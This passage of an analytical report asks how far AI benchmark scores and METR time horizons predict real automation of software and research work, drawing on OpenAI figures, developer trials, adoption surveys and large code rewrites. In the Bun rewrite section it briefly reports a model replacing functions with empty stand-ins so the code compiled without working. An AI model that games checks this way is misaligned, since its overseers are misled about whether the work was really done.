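| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 56% |

OpenAI's agents were 21 to 24 points below the prediction in October. The real gap may be larger, because an 8-hour time horizon is low for the best models of late 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed 8 hours in February.

Applying the formula in reverse, with the same slope, gives a 50% horizon of 40 to 45 minutes for OpenAI's March figures and 2.5 to 3 hours for its October figures. That would be a doubling every three to four months, slightly faster than the 131 days in METR's data. By this rough estimate, OpenAI's agents had a much shorter horizon on real research tasks than the best models had on METR's tasks, but it grew at least as fast.

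Some of that growth may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, rather than from better agents. Between August 1 and October 18, OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers had delegated only these two kinds of work and raised the share of monitoring from 20% to 60%, the overall success rate would have risen by about 22 percentage points without any improvement in the agents. The actual increase for tasks of two to four hours was 23 points. OpenAI cautions that its figures do not isolate changes in ability.

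### Why the two sets of figures are hard to compare

METR grades its tasks with programs written for them, but OpenAI has no such programs for its researchers' everyday requests. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, a September 2026 post, describes how the company judged success at the time. An AI agent classified each session and estimated how long the task would have taken a person. OpenAI excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes. It updated its method for the November figures, so these details may have changed.

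An AI judge can accept bad work or reject good work. The judge for the Remote Labor Index accepted far too much work by newer models. Leaving out uncertain sessions could also skew the success rate. A researcher may never follow up on mediocre work, and if such sessions are classed as "uncertain", the rate among the rest will be too high.

Counting only unaided successes, by contrast, tends to understate what agents can do alone. In the September data, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks. Some of those agents would have failed without help, but others might have succeeded alone if the researcher had waited. Agents in METR's tests work without such interventions.

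The human timings may be the largest problem. METR's contractors are new to the code they work on, so METR compares its tasks to ones that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in the stated time. OpenAI's estimates are for work its own researchers do, and an experienced researcher may need three hours for something that would take a newcomer much longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes a small test of this on METR's own code, in which contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Even if newcomers took only three times as long, OpenAI's 3-hour tasks would count as 9-hour tasks on METR's scale. A model with an 8-hour horizon would have a 47% chance of success on them, almost exactly the rate OpenAI reported.

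The two results are therefore compatible with METR's time horizon being accurate. But a manager who takes "8 hours" to mean an experienced employee's working day will still expect too much from the model.

### Messier tasks

Real tasks may also be harder for AI than METR's because they are less tidy. To test this, METR gave each of its longer tasks one point for every sign of what it calls messiness, out of a list of 16. The signs include a situation that changes while the model is working, mistakes that can't be undone, a need for real-time coordination, and instructions that don't say how the result will be scored.

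METR's own tasks were quite clean, averaging 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that models did worse on messy tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict. Each additional point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. If that still held in 2026, tasks only three points messier than METR's average would account for the whole gap of 24 percentage points between the 70% prediction and OpenAI's 46%. But the models in that analysis date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may handle messy tasks better.

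Success rates on the messier tasks started lower but rose at a similar pace, and METR saw no sign of a plateau. This is some evidence that models were not improving only at neat, benchmark-like problems. It covers only moderately messy work, though, because no task in the suite was as messy as writing a research paper.

METR's newer tests include work that depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results are consistent with those from Epoch AI's own tasks, where models did best on clearly defined work. They also fit what OpenAI's researchers said in interviews, where they criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly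 half of tasks that take researchers* (2026).

Reinforcement learning suits programming and mathematics because programs can check the answers. It is harder to use when nobody will know for months whether a research direction was good. METR's time horizons may therefore be a good guide to AI ability only on the kinds of work that this training improves most.

### The 2025 trial of experienced developers

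Whether a model saves developers time depends on more than how many tasks it succeeds at, so METR also ran an experiment on developers' speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 tasks from those projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features, averaging about two hours each.

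For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took. Each developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers could not produce the result.

Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%.

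The researchers considered 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it when it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, so AI had less to add. The projects were large and complex, and much of what a programmer needed to know about them was not written down. The AI's output was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent time reading and correcting even the ones they kept.

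Inexperience with Cursor may have contributed, since more than half of the developers had not used it before. The researchers saw no clear improvement over the first few dozen hours of use. The one developer who had used Cursor for more than 50 hours worked faster with AI, but one person is very little evidence.

METR's time horizons were consistent with this disappointing result. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of the time-horizon paper, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at around 50 minutes. With the slope used earlier, that implies a 32% chance of completing a two-hour task. METR later gave the model 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects. The formula predicts about 40% success on these tasks, and the model achieved 38%. With so few tasks, the match is partly luck. None of the attempts that METR reviewed was ready to merge, so even an accurate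 horizon was little guide to how much work remained for the developer.

Because the developers' estimates were so far off, reports that AI saves time warrant caution when they rest only on people's impressions. In a survey included in OpenAI's November report, the median researcher said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to frontier agents. These researchers value the agents highly, but they could be misjudging the benefit, as the developers in the trial did.

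The 19% slowdown is now a dated result, which applies to the tools of early 2025 and to developers working on code they knew very well. Within a year, the best model's estimated time horizon grew from about 50 minutes to about 12 hours.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a larger trial of the same kind in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new participants took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thought the true benefit was probably larger than these estimates.

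The main reason was that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 also contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Those were likely the tasks on which AI helped most.

If developers hold back tasks on which AI helps, a trial can miss most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the others. The true saving is 25%. If the developer holds back four of the five tasks on which AI helps, only one of the six tasks left in the trial benefits from AI, and the measured saving falls to about 8%.

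Measuring time had also become harder. Some developers ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, so the hours they reported for a task no longer clearly reflected their effort on it. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were only weak evidence of how much. It decided to redesign the experiment.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem of missing tasks. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, so nobody had to work without AI. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others had achieved after eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

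Everyone in the pilot had AI, so it can't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. The task was also of the kind models do best, because a script's running time is easy to measure. Still, the pilot is evidence that users benefited from at least part of the improvement in models between February and June 2026, on a task that lasted a full working day.

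## How much of the automation shortfall is measurement error

In software, measurement error probably explains less than half of the automation shortfall, and a reasonable central estimate is about a fifth. The rest is work that models can't yet finish to an employer's standard without help, or that nobody has asked them to do. This estimate is rough because the available figures come from different models and different kinds of work.

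### How to tell the three parts apart

Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark of software bugs. An engineer tries it on new bugs of the same kind, grades its fixes with better tests, and finds that it fixes only 68%, so 12 points of the benchmark score are measurement error.

The company then gives the model its own 100 bugs, along with the files, style guide and reviewers' comments that an employee would get. Its engineers would merge 45 of the fixes, which makes the capability gap 23 points. A year later, the company finds that its staff hand only 20 of every 100 such bugs to the model. The 25-point difference between 45 and 20 is a deployment gap, because the trial had already shown that the model could do that work.

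These invented numbers add up because one company used one model on similar bugs throughout. The real evidence comes from separate sources. Some researchers regraded benchmark answers, others asked maintainers to judge them, and AI companies counted how often their own staff had to step in.

### Applying the division to software

METR's maintainer study provides the cleanest comparison because the tests and the maintainers judged the same fixes. The models' acceptance rate was about 24 points below their test score after METR corrected for strict reviewers. Code that didn't work accounts for 6 to 12 of those points, based on the regrading studies' estimates.

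That gap leaves out much of a programmer's job, such as deciding what to build. A figure from Google DeepMind is closer to actual automation. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88% of the lab's code changes in October 2026 still needed a human to steer or contribute, and about 12% did not. Someone who expected a model that scored 80% to handle 80% of code changes alone would have been wrong by about 68 percentage points.

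For a company with unfamiliar code, a score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified was probably 10 to 15 points too high, which accounts for 15% to 22% of the 68-point shortfall. In the extreme cases, grading errors and familiar code together inflated the score by as little as 5 points or as much as 27.

| Comparison | Total gap in points | Measurement error in points | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing tests and being merged (METR) | 24 | 6 to 12 | 26% to 48% |
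| Score of 80% and changes made without human help (Google DeepMind) | 68 | 5 to 27, probably 10 to 15 | 7% to 40%, probably 15% to 22% |

The second row combines a benchmark score typical of late 2025 with a workplace figure from October 2026, when the best models scored about 95% on the benchmark. Using 95% instead makes the total gap 83 points. If the error rates measured on older models still applied, measurement error would account for 14% to 36% of that gap, so the mismatch in dates doesn't change the answer much.

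The error figures for SWE-bench Verified cannot simply be added together. METR's maintainers rejected about 42% of passing fixes and stricter tests rejected up to 20%, but many of the same fixes would fail both checks, so adding the two rates would count them twice. The figures also use different units. Rejecting 20% of passing fixes lowers an 80% score by 16 points and a 50% score by 10 points. False rejections made scores too low, so they have to be subtracted.

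On some benchmarks, measurement error hid part of the shortfall, so correcting it can leave more to explain. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 64.6% to 95.5% after Scale AI repaired the tasks. Measured against the same 12%, the shortfall would have grown from about 53 points to about 84.

The size of the shortfall also depends on what counts as automation. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share was up from 25% in October 2024 and 50% by fall 2025. A share of 75% leaves almost no shortfall against a score of 80%, but it can overstate automation because human developers review that code, and a person may have decided what it should do and corrected several drafts. The 12% figure can understate automation because a change counts as needing a human even if the person contributed very little.

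### Capability and deployment at AI companies

AI companies can help show whether the automation shortfall comes from limited capability or slow adoption. Their staff have easy access to strong models, know how to use them and have good reasons to try. If people there still have to do much of the work, slow adoption is a weak explanation for the shortfall.

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Even so, its agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help. OpenAI had written in September that people still set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to release a system. Most of the remaining shortfall at OpenAI therefore looks like a capability gap.

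Even at these companies, some of the shortfall has causes other than model capability. Google's engineers mainly use the company's own Gemini models, and The Decoder reports that only some DeepMind employees are allowed to use Anthropic's Claude Code. A researcher may also step in on a task that the agent would have finished alone, or make a decision themselves because the company wants a person to be responsible for it.

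Higher output doesn't show how much faster the whole process goes. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, but considers the real productivity gain unclear. More code may mean more finished products, or only longer programs and more experiments that produce nothing useful. OpenAI likewise expects research as a whole to speed up by less than its counts of code and experiments grow, because other steps can become bottlenecks.

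Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some components were becoming automated. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) covers a late-November interview in which Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress, meaning that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors. The two statements could both be true, because AI can contribute importantly to many steps without measurably speeding up the whole process. The report's finding is better evidence about speed because it concerns the pace of the whole process.

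### What employers and workers report

Outside AI companies, official figures from 2025 show low but rising use. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million businesses, put the share using AI to produce goods or services at 9.7% in early August 2025, up from 3.7% in the fall of 2023.

Surveys with broader questions give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that about 70% of the firms used AI in some way. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and more than 80% of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

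Denmark has some of the best data on workers, because researchers there can link survey answers to official records of pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed likely to be useful. They surveyed the workers in late 2023 and again in 2024. By then, most employers encouraged chatbot use, but the average time saving was only about 3%. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

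These results are too old to describe the models of late 2026. The Danish workers used chatbots that answered questions, not agents that could work on a project for hours. The executives were describing the previous three years, and models were much weaker for most of that time. Their answers about productivity are also impressions, and METR's trial of experienced developers showed how unreliable such impressions can be.

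AI can save a worker a lot of time on particular tasks but only a little across the whole job. If it halves the time needed for tasks that take up 6% of the working week, the worker saves 3% of the week.

Checking the output reduces the saving further. By the formula in OpenAI's GDPval paper, a professional who let GPT-5 try each task first would have saved about 11% of their time, after subtracting the time spent reviewing the model's work. If a quarter of the job were such tasks, the total saving would be less than 3%, even if everyone used the model whenever it could help. Low productivity gains therefore don't prove that adoption is low.

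### Why low adoption doesn't show that scores were inflated

The share of work that firms automate is roughly the share that models can do to an acceptable standard, multiplied by the fraction of that work firms delegate to them. Suppose a survey finds that AI does 6% of the work in some industry. Models might be able to do 60% of the work while firms delegate a tenth of that, or models might be able to do only 12% while firms delegate half. The survey result would be the same, but a benchmark score of 60% would be accurate in the first case and far too high in the second.

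To tell these cases apart, someone has to give the model a fair sample of the industry's work and check the results. High adoption wouldn't prove that scores were accurate either, since firms may buy a product because of an inflated score and be slow to notice its mistakes.

High prices can delay automation even when benchmark scores are accurate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) combines price data from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI and finds that much recent benchmark progress depended on more expensive models. A model with a record score may therefore be too expensive for everyday use. But the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly five to ten a year. At that rate, a task that costs $100 in AI fees when a model first manages it would cost $10 to $20 a year later. Price can explain a delay of a year or two for many uses, but it does not explain well why tasks that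 models have done well for longer remain unautomated.

### Rival explanations

Researchers at Epoch AI argue that benchmarks diverged from economic impact mainly because benchmark makers weren't trying to measure it. The makers wanted to track research progress, so they needed tasks that were easy to grade and just beyond what current models could do. In 2016, few people working on language models considered using them for paid work, so realistic office projects would have seemed pointless as tests. Burnham recalled on Epoch AI's podcast that around 2019 it wasn't clear that benchmarks correlated with anything.

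The pattern of scores supports this explanation. Models did much better on self-contained bug fixes and office documents than on freelance projects or Epoch AI's own work. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) adds that, in the organisation's polling, people who used AI at work still mostly used it for only part of a task. One would expect this if models could do only the parts that resemble a test.

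But narrow tasks can't be the whole explanation. METR had maintainers review fixes for tasks in SWE-bench Verified itself, and they still found many of the fixes unacceptable. Designers have since built broader tests. If scores on those tests approach 100% and employers still delegate little work to AI, it will be hard to blame the choice of tasks.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on the slow spread of new technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products, which each move at their own pace. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor brought little benefit until owners had redesigned the building and the way people worked in it. On this view, firms must also reorganise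 to gain much from better AI models, and most of that work still lies ahead.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also long argued that models are less reliable than their average scores suggest. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models and found only small improvements in reliability despite large gains in capability.

An average score doesn't show whether a model fails on the same tasks every time. Of two models that score 80%, one might always solve the same 80 of 100 tasks, while the other might have an 80% chance of solving each task on any attempt. A company could give the first model only those 80 tasks and stop checking its work, but it would have to check everything the second model did. Both scores are accurate, so the extra checking isn't due to measurement error.

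Unreliability also makes it hard to distinguish a capability gap from a deployment gap. An employer may decline to use a model that does most of a job well because nobody can tell in advance which results will be wrong. In a survey, that looks like slow adoption, although a more reliable model would fix it. Similarly, Epoch AI guesses that adoption will rise once models can operate ordinary software quickly and dependably, since many people still use AI only through chat apps.

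Others think that people already underuse what models can do. For example, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who teaches entrepreneurship, describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter about equipment that local governments were planning to buy. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues.

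Mollick would have been impressed to get such a plan from a team of MBA students. He ended the experiment before the model could run the business, partly because he feared it would take customers' money without giving them good value. He thought a few hours of human work a week would make a real attempt possible.

In another test, the model built a website that recreated a demanding literature course W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull, and the next was a childish game. The model made each correction within minutes but identified none of the problems itself.

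Examples like these suggest that a person with good judgment and a few hours could get much more out of the models than most firms do. The examples are weaker evidence about whole occupations, because one experienced user chose them. Mollick points out that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many. Some of the apparent shortfall would therefore remain even if every employer used today's models as well as he does.

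### Large rewrites with automatic checks

Some software work did become much faster in 2026. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner, who created Bun, wanted to move it to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes.

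Sumner began by talking with Claude for about three hours, which produced a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust. After a trial on three files, the system translated all 1,448. One copy of the model wrote each new file, and at least two others checked it for mistakes without seeing the first copy's reasoning. At the peak, about 64 copies worked at once. When the parts were first combined, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and the copies worked through them.

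The translation then had to pass Bun's existing tests. These are written in TypeScript, so they needed no changes to check the Rust version. On Linux, the suite has about 60,000 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code once everything passed on all six platforms, and says he skipped or deleted no tests.

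Automatic checks did not remove the need for supervision. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, the model replaced some troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which compiled but did not do the work. He noticed this and changed the reviewers' instructions. He also read much of the code himself.

More than a million checks failed to catch some broken code, and the finished version introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has since fixed. In one case, Rust dropped a line of code from release builds because it was inside a debugging-only check, which broke a feature that updates web pages during development.

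The AI fees came to about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that the work would have taken about a year for three engineers who knew the code. At the $150 an hour that METR paid developers in its first trial, three engineers working 2,000 hours each would cost $900,000. This comparison somewhat understates the cost of using AI, because the fees exclude Sumner's own time and the reviews that followed.

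Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and has an interest in the story. But the result is easy to check. Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun in his copy of Claude Code, which fits Sumner's statement that Anthropic had already switched Claude Code to the Rust version.

GitHub reported a similar project, in which it rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months (Engineer's Codex, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, 2026). One engineer led most of the work, with support from a team. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Google also says that agents and developers completed a complex code migration six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier.

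These projects are successes that companies chose to publicise, so they can't show how often such attempts fail. They also may not replace existing jobs. Sumner says the realistic alternative was to leave Bun in Zig and keep fixing its bugs one by one. A rewrite that nobody would otherwise have paid for is a benefit, but it doesn't reduce the hours that programmers spend on their usual work, and an employment survey would miss it.

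Still, the projects are good evidence that strong programming scores reflected a useful skill. They resemble MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR in which a model has to recreate a program from its documentation and a working copy whose code it can't see. Adamczewski said on Epoch AI's podcast that the best models could recreate a Markdown converter of about 16,000 lines, which he guessed would take an engineer several weeks without AI. The models hadn't yet completed the hardest programs, of roughly 100,000 lines. Bun was several times larger, but its translators could read the original code, which made the task easier.

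Models also did nearly as well on MirrorCode when they wrote in less common programming languages, according to Epoch AI, so they are less likely to have succeeded mainly by recalling familiar code. The skill seems to carry over to new programs as long as the required behaviour is precisely specified and the model can test its own progress.

Google DeepMind's 88% covers a wider range of work. A programmer adding a feature often has to find out what users want, choose between designs and decide whether the result is worth keeping, and there is no older program whose behaviour would settle those questions. The contrast with the rewrites suggests that much of the human help goes into such decisions, although Google's figure doesn't measure what people contributed.

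Scores therefore seem to carry over best to real work judged by the same standard as the test, and a similar subject is not enough. METR's maintainers also cared about code quality, whereas Sumner could accept code that closely imitated the old program because he wanted to preserve what Bun already did.
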